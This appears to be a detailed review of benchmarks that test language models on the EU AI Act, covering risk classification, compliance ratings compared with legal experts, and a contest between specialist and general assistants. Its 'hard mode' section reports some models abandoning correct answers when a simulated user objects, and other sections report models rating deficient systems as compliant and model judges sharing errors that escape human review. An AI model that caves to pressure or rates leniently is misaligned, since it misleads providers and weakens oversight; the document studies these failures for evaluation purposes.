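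Three members of the team checked a sample of 30 cases and agreed with almost all the labels. But they found that the stories lacked coherence and often used abstract legal terms, such as "provider", for the people and companies involved.

Random guessing would get about a third of the cases right. In the original tests, two small models got about 50% right and the best model, QwQ-32B, got 78%. Mistral-7B identified fewer than 8% of the permitted cases, however the team prompted it. It correctly classified nearly every case outside the Act's scope because it used the "out of scope" label far too often.

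Telling the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. GPT-4o-mini fell from 74% to 67% and DeepSeek-R1 from 73% to 61%, though one small model improved by 15 points. Retrieval also had mixed results. Accuracy rose when Li and colleagues instead gave the models the applicable provisions directly, along with notes on who sends what information to whom. The models could use the right passages when they had them, but retrieval often failed to find them.

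### Newer models on the same cases

Li, Chen and colleagues (*ContextLens*, 2026) ran newer models on 600 of these cases. They also tested their own method, in which the model answers the checker's questions about each story and a program uses the answers to follow the checker's branches to a verdict.

| Model | Asked directly | With retrieval | With ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7% | not reported | 86.6% |
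| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | not reported | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | not reported | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | not reported | 86.3% |
| o3-mini | 84.8% | 77.8% | 85.1% |

None of the tests in this section includes a general-purpose model released after August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of December 2026. When asked directly, GPT-5 scored ten points below o3-mini, an older and smaller model. The paper does not explain why, but a model that understands the law better might lose marks on stories like EmotionSense, where the label does not follow from the text.

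The large gains from ContextLens are weak evidence that the method improves legal judgement. The team rebuilt the checker that had produced the labels, so the models were working with something close to the marking scheme. In the paper's tests on EU data protection law, where most labels come from real enforcement cases and company privacy policies, the method lowered GPT-5's score from 88% to 82% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 92% to 83%.

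ContextLens also records which of the checker's questions a story leaves unanswered. With GPT-4o-mini, each of the 600 stories had at least one such gap, with an average of 5.5 per story. These counts may be too high, because the program treats every "none of the above" answer as a gap, even when that is the right answer.

Small differences between models' scores on this test are weak evidence that one model is better than another, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 73%, 81% and 84% in three papers by overlapping teams. The 81% comes from *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model with 7 billion parameters on most of the cases and tested it on the rest. Training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 84.3%, above that of DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times its size. The smaller model may have learned more about the law, or only about how this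 checker and GPT-4o produce cases. A second benchmark from the same university helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### Safety Compliance

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) split the Act into its individual provisions and had DeepSeek-V3.1 write two cases for each, one that violates the law and one that complies with it. Each case includes parties, facts, legal issues and arguments from both sides. This gave 1,684 cases, half for training and half for testing. The only possible answers are "prohibited" and "permitted", so guessing would get 50%.

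| Model | Accuracy on the AI Act cases |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety filter | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% |
| Context Reasoner | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.7% |
| Compliance Reasoner, trained on this benchmark | 66.9% |

Context Reasoner did no better here than models without special legal training. Its training on PrivaCI-Bench did not help it with other cases about the same Act. A company buying a tool with a high benchmark score should therefore ask whether the vendor trained it on cases like those in the benchmark.

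General models did only slightly better than chance, and most differences between them are within the margin of error, about three percentage points either way for 842 test cases. Flaws in the test cases may explain the low scores, since many cases probably leave out the deciding fact or have a label that does not follow from the law. Even DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote the cases, matched the intended verdict only 59% of the time.

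Three doctoral students in computational linguistics and law rated 50 of the AI Act cases highly for their fit with the law, coherence and relevance. Hu, Jing and colleagues do not report asking anyone to judge the cases without seeing the labels, so the ratings do not show whether people would independently reach the same verdicts.

The general models got between 51% and 54% of the cases on banned practices (Article 5) right, whereas a mid-sized model with retrieval found 89% of the prohibited systems in the AI Act Evaluation Benchmark. One likely reason is that every violation here has a lawful counterpart about the same provision, so a model can't identify a violation just from a word such as "subliminal". But training on this benchmark raised the final model's score on these cases to only 54%, which suggests that many of the labels are unreliable.

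This benchmark also provides little evidence of how well models classify high-risk systems. The published percentages work out to 320 of the 842 test cases on the Act's general provisions, such as scope and definitions, and only 67 on the chapter about high-risk systems. That chapter consists mostly of duties, and a provider who breaks one has a non-compliant system rather than one that Article 5 bans. Many of the cases therefore test whether a model can assess compliance, although the answers are "prohibited" and "permitted".

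### An early result from GPT-4

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest figure of this kind, which is also the oldest. It used GPT-4 to generate 138 uses of facial recognition and classify them under the Act. GPT-4 classified 10 as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low risk. Compliance experts then reviewed these classifications, and the majority view matched GPT-4's in 94.5% of cases.

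The experts saw GPT-4's verdict and reasoning before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that the experts might have defaulted to the labels they saw. The experts also agreed with each other much less (Fleiss' kappa of 0.49) than their majority agreed with GPT-4 (0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters).

Nine of the 13 experts came from Prolific, an online platform for paid survey participants, where the researchers selected people who probably reviewed AI systems in a legal role. One of three attention checks showed participants a prohibited use with a false "low risk" label and a made-up justification. Participants had to pass only two checks, so someone who accepted the false label could still take part.

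The majority was also sometimes wrong. GPT-4 classified a system that identifies suspects in recorded video as high-risk, because the Act's ban covers only real-time identification. Two of the three experts said it should be prohibited because it could violate privacy. When GPT-4 put a bank's identity check in the lowest category, experts objected, partly because they saw a chance of fraud, although Annex III does not list systems that only verify identity. GPT-4's answers fit the Act's text better in both cases, but the study counted them as errors.

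## Compliance ratings compared with those of legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, October 2025, revised February 2026) tested how closely language models' compliance assessments match those of people with legal training. Ten models and six people rated the same 120 excerpts of technical documentation for compliance with the AI Act.

Every system in the benchmark is high-risk by design, and the models never have to decide which risk category a system belongs to. The results are therefore evidence only of how well models assess compliance, and a model that does well may still misclassify systems.

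### Documents with planted violations

Providers rarely publish the technical documentation of their AI systems, so Marino and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write some. It first described fictional systems for eight uses on the Annex III list: road traffic safety, gas supply, grading students, monitoring exams, recruitment, dismissal, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. For each system, it then wrote a "compliance profile" setting out whether and how the system would breach one article of the Act. Finally, it wrote documentation to fit the profile, without commenting on whether the system was lawful.

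The benchmark covers five articles: Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, Article 12 on record-keeping, Article 14 on human oversight, and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The team steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. In the prompt, they asked for violations that were "subtle and not blatant", because shorter prompts had produced obvious ones.

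The answer key comes from the human ratings. Two of the six annotators were qualified lawyers, three were law graduates and one was a law student. Only two specialised in AI regulation, because few experts on the Act were willing to do such long annotations. Three annotators rated each excerpt, from 1 for a very low probability of compliance to 5 for a very high one. They were to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt, and could look things up but not use language models. The models received the same excerpts, the text of the relevant article and very similar instructions, but no outside sources.

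The annotators also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and 276 of their 360 ratings were 4 or 5.

The annotators gave 154 compliance ratings of 4 or 5. The 40 or so excerpts written to comply can account for at most 120 of them, so at least 34 high ratings went to excerpts with a planted violation. The annotators may have missed the violation or decided that it did not breach the article, or gpt-4.1-mini may have failed to convey it. The benchmarks in the previous section took their answers from the intended category. A test that likewise took its answers from the profiles would have counted every high rating of an excerpt with a planted violation as a human error.

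### Weighted kappa

The main measure of agreement is quadratically weighted kappa, which compares the model's rating of each excerpt with the median, or middle, of the three human ratings. It treats a large disagreement as much worse than a small one:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O(i, j) ÷ Σ(i − j)²E(i, j)

Here O(i, j) is the share of excerpts that the experts rate i and the model rates j. E(i, j) is the share expected by chance, given how often the experts and the model each use each rating. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

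Suppose the experts rate four excerpts 1, 2, 4 and 5. Model A gives 2, 2, 4 and 5, and model B gives 4, 2, 4 and 5. Both match the experts on three of the four excerpts. Model A misses the other by one point, so its average squared difference is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Model B misses it by three points, so its average is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. The average squared difference expected by chance, found by pairing every expert rating with every model rating, is 4.25 for both models. Model A's kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25 ÷ 4.25, or 0.94, and model B's is 1 − 2.25 ÷ 4.25, or 0.47.

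A model that gave every excerpt the same rating would have a kappa of 0, however often that rating was right. Kappa also falls when a model is consistently too lenient, which doesn't affect rank correlation. OpenAI's o3 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the excerpts about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.78, but o3 mini's kappa is 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 4's is 0.77.

### Results for ten models

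| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from experts, in points | Same rating | Higher than experts | Lower than experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
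| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the median expert's on 113 of the 120 excerpts. All ten models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and a search in early December 2026 found no results for newer models on the same excerpts. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well today's leading models would do.

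The models relied heavily on being given the text of the law. When Marino and colleagues gave GPT-4o the article's number without its text, its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654.

Training on legal material did not make up for a weaker model. Two open models built for legal work, Saul-7B and Saul-54B, had kappas of 0.183 and 0.596, both below that of o3 mini. Saul-54B's ratings were on average 0.79 points too lenient, more than those of any of the ten general models.

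### Lenient models and harsher instructions

Compared with the median expert, o3 mini rated 65 excerpts higher and only two lower. No model can overrate an excerpt that the experts gave a 5, so o3 mini overrated an even larger share of the excerpts they rated below 5.

Half of the models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were instead slightly stricter than the experts on average. Leniency therefore depends on the model, and even closely related models can differ. For example, o3 was too strict about as often as GPT-4o was too lenient.

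A lenient rating does more harm when it raises a 3 to a 4, which could let a deficient system pass, than when it raises a 4 to a 5. Marino and colleagues also scored the models by counting ratings of 4 and 5 as compliant and anything lower as non-compliant. On this measure, o3 mini's F1 for finding compliant excerpts was 0.736. It almost never rated an excerpt too low, so its recall must have been close to 1. With a recall of 1, precision is F1 ÷ (2 − F1), or about 0.58, which means the median expert would have failed roughly 40% of the excerpts that o3 mini passed.

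An obvious remedy is to ask for stricter ratings. The team tested this on GPT-4o by changing the standard prompt, which asked for "rigorous but fair" scores, to ask for critical scores that were "harsh but fair".

| GPT-4o with | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average difference from experts | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| No instruction on tone | 0.759 | 0.842 | +0.492 | 0.575 |
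| Harsh prompt | 0.722 | 0.791 | +0.125 | 0.642 |
| Standard prompt, no text of the article | 0.654 | 0.752 | +0.583 | 0.717 |

The harsh prompt removed most of the leniency but made the ratings less accurate. More of the ratings were now too low. These cancelled out some of the high ones in the average difference but increased the average size of the error. The fall in rank correlation shows that the prompt also moved GPT-4o's ranking of the systems further from the experts' ranking.

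A company that sees only the average difference would think the harsh prompt had nearly solved the problem. If a model ranks systems well but is too lenient, raising the pass mark is probably safer than using a harsh prompt, because it doesn't change the ranking. The company would need some expert ratings of its own to set the pass mark.

### How far the experts agreed with one another

Marino and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters, even when different people rate different excerpts. Alpha is 1 − D(o) ÷ D(e), where D(o) is the observed disagreement between people who rated the same excerpt and D(e) is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were spread over the excerpts at random. The annotators' alpha was 0.651, so they disagreed about 35% as much as expected by chance. Their agreement was much better than in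 the Delft experiment on classification, but just below the conventional minimum of 0.67.

An excerpt about the fictional SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, which predicts hazards on city roads, illustrates what the annotators disagreed about. Its developers trained the system mostly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% too low on average. The developers reweighted the data but could not fully correct the problem, and they added a warning to the instructions.

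Article 10 requires data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The three annotators rated SafeRoute 2, 3 and 3, and all of them noticed the gap in the data. The one who gave a 2 found the developers' justifications unreasonable, but did not give a 1 because Article 10 has few clear-cut requirements. Another gave a 3 partly because the excerpt lacked information on how well the corrections had worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave a 3, on the grounds that the developers had identified and documented the bias, as the article requires, but had not resolved it. This is a competent reading, though a 2 would have been equally reasonable.

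A median can also hide much larger disagreements. If three experts rated an excerpt 1, 5 and 5, the median would be 5. A model that rated it 5 would get full marks, even though one expert thought the system almost certainly broke the law. A provider would want to know about that opinion, because a regulator might share it.

A model's agreement with the median is also not directly comparable with agreement between two experts, because the median of three ratings is steadier than any single rating and therefore easier to match. Suppose each expert's rating combines a view they all share with an independent error, and any two experts correlate at 0.65. An equally reliable fourth expert would then correlate with the average of the first three at 0.65 ÷ √((1 + 2 × 0.65) ÷ 3), or about 0.74. A model that reproduced the shared view perfectly would reach about 0.92. The benchmark uses kappa and the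 median, which behave much like correlation and the average here, so these figures are a rough guide to its scores. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, at about 0.77, did about as well as another expert might have, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did better.

A second test supports this estimate. Three annotators rated 60 excerpts, and the team compared each model with each annotator in turn. A model passed against an annotator if its ratings were closer than that annotator's to the ratings of the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none.

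The three best models could therefore have replaced most of the annotators without making the ratings less consistent. This shows that the models predicted the annotators' ratings well, not that they understood the law better. The annotators may also have made some of the same errors, since the same team member trained them all. If they shared a mistaken reading of an article, a model that read it correctly would score lower.

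Marino and colleagues asked the annotators to flag any excerpts they found difficult, in order to separate the clear excerpts from the disputed ones. The annotators flagged very few, perhaps because people are poor at noticing which cases are hard. The spread of the ratings would probably be a better indicator of which excerpts are disputed.

### When models agree with each other

Some models agreed with each other more than with the experts. The kappa between GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini was 0.92, while their kappas with the median expert were 0.775 and 0.730. Each rated 42.5% of the excerpts too high, and they must have made many of the same mistakes.

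*Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes a compliance monitoring system in which disagreement between model judges signals that a person should decide. This is sensible when the models make different errors. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini would rarely have disagreed, so a person would have seen few of the cases that both got wrong. Pairing GPT-4o with o3 (kappa between the two, 0.57) would have sent many more cases to a person, including some that one of the two had rated correctly.

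### Honest documents, one article at a time

The instructions for the planted violations ruled out lies and missing details in the documentation, so that every flaw would be in the system itself and described truthfully. SafeRoute's documentation, for example, gives the exact figures that count against it. A provider hoping to pass might leave such figures out or, if it knew that a model would read the text, write whatever models tend to rate highly. AIReg-Bench measures how well models judge a truthful, detailed description, which is easier than noticing what has been left out.

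The test also leaves out most of the discussion involved in a real assessment. Before building it, the team interviewed six compliance professionals, who described a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. An assessor who read that SafeRoute had reweighted its data would ask for the results. In the benchmark, each model had to rate compliance from one text without asking questions.

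Each excerpt addresses a single article, but a high-risk system has to meet all of them together. The same facts can matter under several articles. For example, SafeRoute's low risk scores for outlying areas concern data under Article 10 and are also a known risk that the provider must manage under Article 9. The benchmark leaves out Article 11 on technical documentation and Article 13 on information for deployers, and it includes no biometric systems. It reflects the law as it stood in September 2025, before the amendment and any of the technical standards that will specify what these articles require.

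Model judges sometimes prefer text from their own family, as an experiment with job applications cited in *Who judges the judges?* showed. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini wrote the excerpts, but OpenAI's models did not consistently favour them. GPT-4o and o3 mini were too lenient, while GPT-5 and o3 were slightly too strict.

Real documentation would make a better test, and Marino and colleagues encourage companies to publish anonymised examples. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a benchmark of complete systems, including their training data, model weights, code and logs as well as their documents. The benchmark is still only a proposal, but it would let a model check whether a provider's claims were true.

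### Newer models on related tasks

Few other studies compare models with experts on the AI Act, though *PASTA* (2026) had three legal experts rate how well descriptions of AI models comply with parts of it. The most recent comparison, *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), introduces a tool that turns the Act's articles into specific requirements for a given system. Five AI ethics experts rated 37 of these requirements, as did Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those in AIReg-Bench.

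Claude Opus 5.5 and the majority of the experts agreed that all 37 requirements were correct and complete. The experts gave almost everything a 4 or 5, so approving every requirement without reading it would have matched the majority just as well. The perfect agreement therefore doesn't show that the model is more reliable than those tested in AIReg-Bench. On clarity, the model matched the majority on 31 of the 37 requirements, while approving all of them would have matched it on 35.

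The experts' alpha was slightly below zero for correctness and completeness, although any two experts' ratings fell on the same side of the line between 3 and 4 more than 90% of the time. When nearly all ratings are high, chance alone produces almost as much agreement, and alpha can fall below zero if some experts rate slightly more generously than others. AIReg-Bench avoids this problem because its planted violations spread the ratings over the whole scale.

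The experts also judged whether each requirement was specific to the system. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that seven were not, and the study counts six of these verdicts as errors because most of the experts judged the requirement specific. But the seven include all six requirements that at least one expert had called unspecific, so most of these errors concern requirements on which the experts disagreed. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues note that a worked example in the instructions may have led both the model and the dissenting experts to call requirements unspecific.

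Outside the AI Act, the evidence on leniency is mixed. In *CXBench* (2026), a software engineering expert and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol judged whether an AI agent had followed the required procedures in 120 customer service cases. The model passed 33 cases, ten of which the expert failed, and it failed four that the expert passed. The expert found that the agent had broken the rules in 93 cases, which partly explains why such a large share of the model's passes were wrong. In *EADC* (2026), which tests how well models answer compliance questions, a model judge's scores for 36 answers were on average only 0.03 points higher than a human's.

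The same model can also be strict on one task and lenient on another. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compared how five models and 26 human experts scored assessments of how risky merchants are, and the models almost always gave higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was slightly stricter than the legal experts in AIReg-Bench, scored its own assessments 1.14 points higher than the human experts did. GPT-5.1 scored its own almost exactly as the experts did. To find out how lenient its model is, a company has to compare it with experts on the kind of documents the model will assess.

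## A contest of general models and specialist products

The 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge tested whether specialist products answer questions about the AI Act better than general language models do. Marco Virgolin, Thomas Haszprunar and Maximilian Regenold ran it for regenold, a German regulatory consultancy, and reported the results in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* in November 2026. They put 110 questions to five purpose-built assistants and three general systems. Most questions test knowledge of the law, but some require classifying a system described in a sentence or two.

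### Questions, criteria and scores

One expert prepared the questions, partly from drafts that a small OpenAI model had generated from random passages of the Act, and a second expert reviewed them. Each question has up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet, and most also have a list of articles that the answer should cite. For example, the only criterion for the question of how the Act defines "risk" is that the answer must mention the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

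The contest has two measures of correctness. Loose correctness is the share of all criteria that a system meets. Strict correctness is the share of questions on which it meets every criterion. Suppose a test has three questions, with one, two and four criteria, and a system meets all of them except one of the four. Its loose correctness is 6 out of 7, or 86%, but its strict correctness is 2 out of 3, or 67%.

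Another OpenAI model, gpt-5.4, judged whether each answer met the criteria. A program scored the citations in the same two ways, loosely by article and strictly by paragraph. It also deducted points for answers longer than the reference answer, for surplus citations, and for slowness, at one point per second. A mark for professional tone brought the total to eight measures. The overall score is their geometric mean, the eighth root of their product, so one very low mark pulls it down.

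Two of the three general systems used OpenAI's gpt-5.5, released in the second quarter of 2026. One could search the web, and the other used basic retrieval, which fetched five excerpts from the Act for each question. The third general system was an unnamed search-based model from early 2025. The specialist products came from four companies and a university lab, none of which saw the questions beforehand. They did not have to disclose which language models they used, so some of these products may run on the same models as the general systems.

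### Equally correct, but shorter

The table shows the results when each system answered a question once, with no earlier conversation. The last column applies the contest's formula to the published measures.

| System | Type | Every criterion met | Answer conciseness | Citation conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | specialist | 89.1% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 91.7% |
| Ansvar AI | specialist | 90.3% | 77.3% | 57.5% | 86.6% |
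| gpt-5.5 with retrieval | general | 89.4% | 67.2% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | general | 89.1% | 67.9% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| Antifragile AI | specialist | 81.2% | 51.9% | 50.9% | 75.8% |
| Search-based model | general | 70.9% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Anonymous company | specialist | 80.6% | 39.6% | 41.1% | 64.9% |
| Anonymous university lab | specialist | 62.7% | 74.1% | 68.2% | 61.4% |

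Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three general systems overall. The other three specialists scored below both versions of gpt-5.5. These results do not support the claim that the consultancy regenold made in its call for entries, *EU AI Act Q&A Benchmark Competition* (2026), that generic agents were not enough for regulated work and that purpose-built systems were "necessary".

The two winners and gpt-5.5 answered about the same number of questions correctly. The top four systems each met every criterion on 98 or 99 of the 110 questions. With so few questions, a score of 98 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 94%.

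Nearly all of the winners' overall lead came from shorter answers and fewer surplus citations. Without the two conciseness measures, the geometric mean is 94.6% for Pharos Labs, 94.5% for Ansvar AI and 94.4% for gpt-5.5 with retrieval. Contestants knew that regenold would score the length of the citation list. The general systems had instructions to answer concisely but none to limit citations, so a better prompt might have closed part of the gap.

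A short list of citations still helps someone who has to check each one, and the two winners were also slightly better at naming the exact paragraph. But a buyer who sees only the overall scores could mistake a more convenient product for a more accurate one.

The overall score can also rank systems in a way few buyers would want. The university lab's system had the lowest correctness and averaged more than 80 seconds per answer. If it had been as fast as the search-based model, its overall score would have risen from 61.4% to 76.8%, above Antifragile AI's, even though Antifragile AI met every criterion on far more questions.

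A smaller study also found that specialisation added little. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for small companies on GPT-5 and gave it special instructions, guidance on the Act, a list of classified uses and updates checked by people. They asked both this assistant and ordinary ChatGPT, using the same model, 100 questions about the Act.

Sillberg and colleagues compared their tool, TESSA, with ChatGPT. In a preliminary assessment made with the help of a language model, 90% of TESSA's answers and 83% of ChatGPT's matched the expected ones. A lawyer specialising in AI regulation then reviewed the assessments and lowered the figures to 71% and 70%, reducing TESSA's lead from seven points to one. The expected answers came partly from the guidance that TESSA had been given, which should have helped it.

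TESSA and ChatGPT each answered every question three times. Both were very consistent, with TESSA scoring 0.969 and ChatGPT 0.976 out of 1. A user who repeats a question to check an answer will usually get the same answer again, whether or not it is right.

### Why the hard questions had more failures

Virgolin and colleagues labelled each question easy, medium or hard. The failure rates below are averages over all eight systems.

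| Difficulty | Questions | Average number of criteria | Criteria missed | Questions with any criterion missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34 | 1.79 | 13.0% | 16.6% |
| Medium | 58 | 2.76 | 8.4% | 15.8% |
| Hard | 18 | 3.72 | 12.6% | 30.8% |

Systems failed hard questions about twice as often as medium ones, but hard questions also have more criteria to meet. A system with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would fail 10% of questions with one criterion and 34% of those with four (1 − 0.9⁴).

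The systems missed about the same share of criteria on hard questions as on easy ones. Difficulty and strict correctness had a correlation of −0.24, which was no longer statistically significant after Virgolin and colleagues controlled for the number of criteria. The contest is therefore weak evidence that the systems do worse on difficult legal points, but it does show that they often leave something out when an answer has several parts.

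### When the user objects

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees with it. To test for this, the team ran every question again in a "hard mode". Each system received a script of nine earlier exchanges about the Act, followed by the question. After it answered, a simulated user said the answer did not seem correct, added "Perhaps your answer contains hallucinations", and asked the question again. The team scored only the second answer.

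| System | Every criterion met, asked once | Every criterion met, hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| gpt-5.5 with retrieval | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Search-based model | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% |

Six systems answered fewer questions correctly after the objection, but none lost more than about five. The other two gained five or six, perhaps because the objection prompted them to correct poor first answers.

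This pressure was mild because the simulated user never proposed a different answer, whereas a provider who hopes its product is not high-risk will push for that classification. Hard mode also combined the objection with a long conversation, so the results don't show the effect of each separately. The script may even have helped, because it contained correct information about some of the topics in the test.

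### The "not necessarily" dispute

The paper lists the questions that systems failed most often, and the table gives six of them in shortened form. Each question has 48 judgements because eight systems answered it in two modes and gpt-5.4 judged each answer three times.

| Question | Failed judgements | What the missed criterion required |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tool that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use high-risk? | 45 of 48 | A clear no |
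| Is a tool that detects decision-making patterns for an Annex III use high-risk? | 43 of 48 | A clear no |
| May a company put a high-risk system to a new, harmless use, and must it keep logs? | 39 of 48 | No logs if the system is not high-risk |
| Which provisions should a gas-supply contractor read? | 39 of 48 | The duties of both providers and deployers |
| What are the Act's risk categories? | 33 of 48 | A note that "limited risk" is not a legal definition, if the answer uses it |
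| Must a company keep logs when a model checks emails for payment confirmations? | 30 of 48 | A clear statement that the use is not high-risk |

On the first question, Pharos Labs' assistant began its answer with "Not necessarily", and gpt-5.4 failed the answer for that phrase, which was listed in the criterion as an example of a wrong answer.

There is a case for answering with a clear no, because a user who asks a yes-or-no question would like to know the usual answer. Recital 53 of the Act lists structuring data and detecting duplicates as narrow procedural tasks, so a tool for these tasks will usually meet condition (a) of the Article 6(3) exemption.

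But the last sentence of Article 6(3), in the text on the European Commission's website, makes a system on the Annex III list "always" high-risk if it profiles people. It is unclear from the question whether the tool does. Suppose a tool reads applicants' reference letters and fills in a table with a column for how reliable each person seems. It structures information for a listed use, but it also profiles people by evaluating their reliability, so it is high-risk and an unqualified "no" would be wrong.

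The European Commission's draft guidelines add further conditions for exemption. For example, a tool for visa files that converts scans into text, sorts documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could be exempt if, among other things, it does not filter out or hide documents. A deduplication tool that hides documents it classifies as redundant might therefore not be exempt.

The Commission published this draft after the contest's cut-off date of 1 May 2026, so the answer key could not reflect it. But the profiling rule was in the original Act, and it also appeared in the hard-mode script, in one of the simulated assistant's answers.

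The text of the law best supports an answer such as "usually not, unless it profiles people or helps to evaluate them". "Not necessarily" is legally correct, but it does not tell the user which outcome is more likely. A test could reasonably deduct marks for usefulness, but it should not mark the answer as legally wrong. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer.

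The label on the second question is even less well supported. The question does not mention the proper human review that condition (c) requires. In the European Commission's draft, a tool that looks for patterns in anonymised hiring data is exempt, but one that also profiles recruiters is not. The question fits both tools equally well.

Changing these two labels would barely affect the scores. Pharos Labs' assistant would go from 98 correct answers to at most 100. The labels could have a larger effect on products, because a vendor who trained an assistant to do well on this test would teach it to ignore the profiling rule. A provider that relied on the assistant could treat a high-risk system as exempt.

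Checking whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived is not on the Annex III list, so the right answer to the question about payment emails is a clear no. In hard mode, gpt-5.5 with retrieval answered that this "would not normally be high-risk" unless it fell within a high-risk category. That qualification was unnecessary because the question already described the use. A qualification helps only when a missing fact could change the answer, and it should tell the user which fact.

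### Plainer errors

In the gas-supply case, a private contractor runs a region's gas supply for the local government. It licenses an AI system from a vendor, adjusts it with local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The contractor asks which parts of the Act it should read to classify the system and itself, and whether it needs a fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out before using them.

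If the system is high-risk, putting its own brand on it makes the contractor a provider under Article 25(1), with the duties in Article 16. The contractor is also a deployer, with the duties in Article 26, because it uses the system in its own work. It does not need to do the impact assessment, because Article 27(1) exempts critical infrastructure, the area of Annex III that includes gas supply.

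Pharos Labs' assistant mentioned the provider's duties but not the deployer's. Most of the other answers failed the same criterion. This error matters because a contractor that followed the advice might prepare its technical documentation but never arrange the monitoring expected of a deployer. Since everything in the answer could be true, nothing in it would alert the contractor to the gap.

The omission matters because the contractor asked what to read, and it needs both sets of duties to answer its own question. The omission would matter less if the system turned out not to be high-risk. Annex III covers only safety components in this area. Under the European Commission's draft, a gas-supply system is high-risk only if it is intended for a company that a member state has formally identified as a critical entity. A tool that predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance is outside the list,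 provided the existing safety systems work independently. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, also narrowed the definition of a safety component.

A multiple-choice test could easily miss this kind of error, because the correct option may lead the model to include a role it would otherwise have left out. Virgolin and colleagues cite a 100-question test of this type on the Act, by Tsalera, Pagiatakis and Papadakis (2026), which compares models with and without retrieval. The format avoids arguments over wording, but a provider with a real question has no list of options.

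Some of the other failures are less clear than the gas-supply case. In the question about a harmless new use, Pharos Labs' assistant answered that the company must still keep the logs for at least six months. To pass, it had to say that logs are unnecessary if the system is not high-risk. This is true, but classification depends on the purpose the provider intended, and a customer's new use does not by itself change that. So the system may well still be high-risk, and the assistant's answer may be right.

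The expected citations have similar problems. One question is about AI systems that interact directly with people, and its answer key lists Articles 50(1) and 50(4). All 16 answers missed at least one of the two, which is a reason to recheck the key. Article 50(1) covers such systems, but 50(4) covers deepfakes and published text, so an answer that left out 50(4) was arguably better than the key.

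### The check on the judge

After the contest, a person reviewed 50 of gpt-5.4's judgements and agreed with all of them. In two of these cases, gpt-5.4 had reached different verdicts across its three attempts, so with less luck the agreement could have been 96%.

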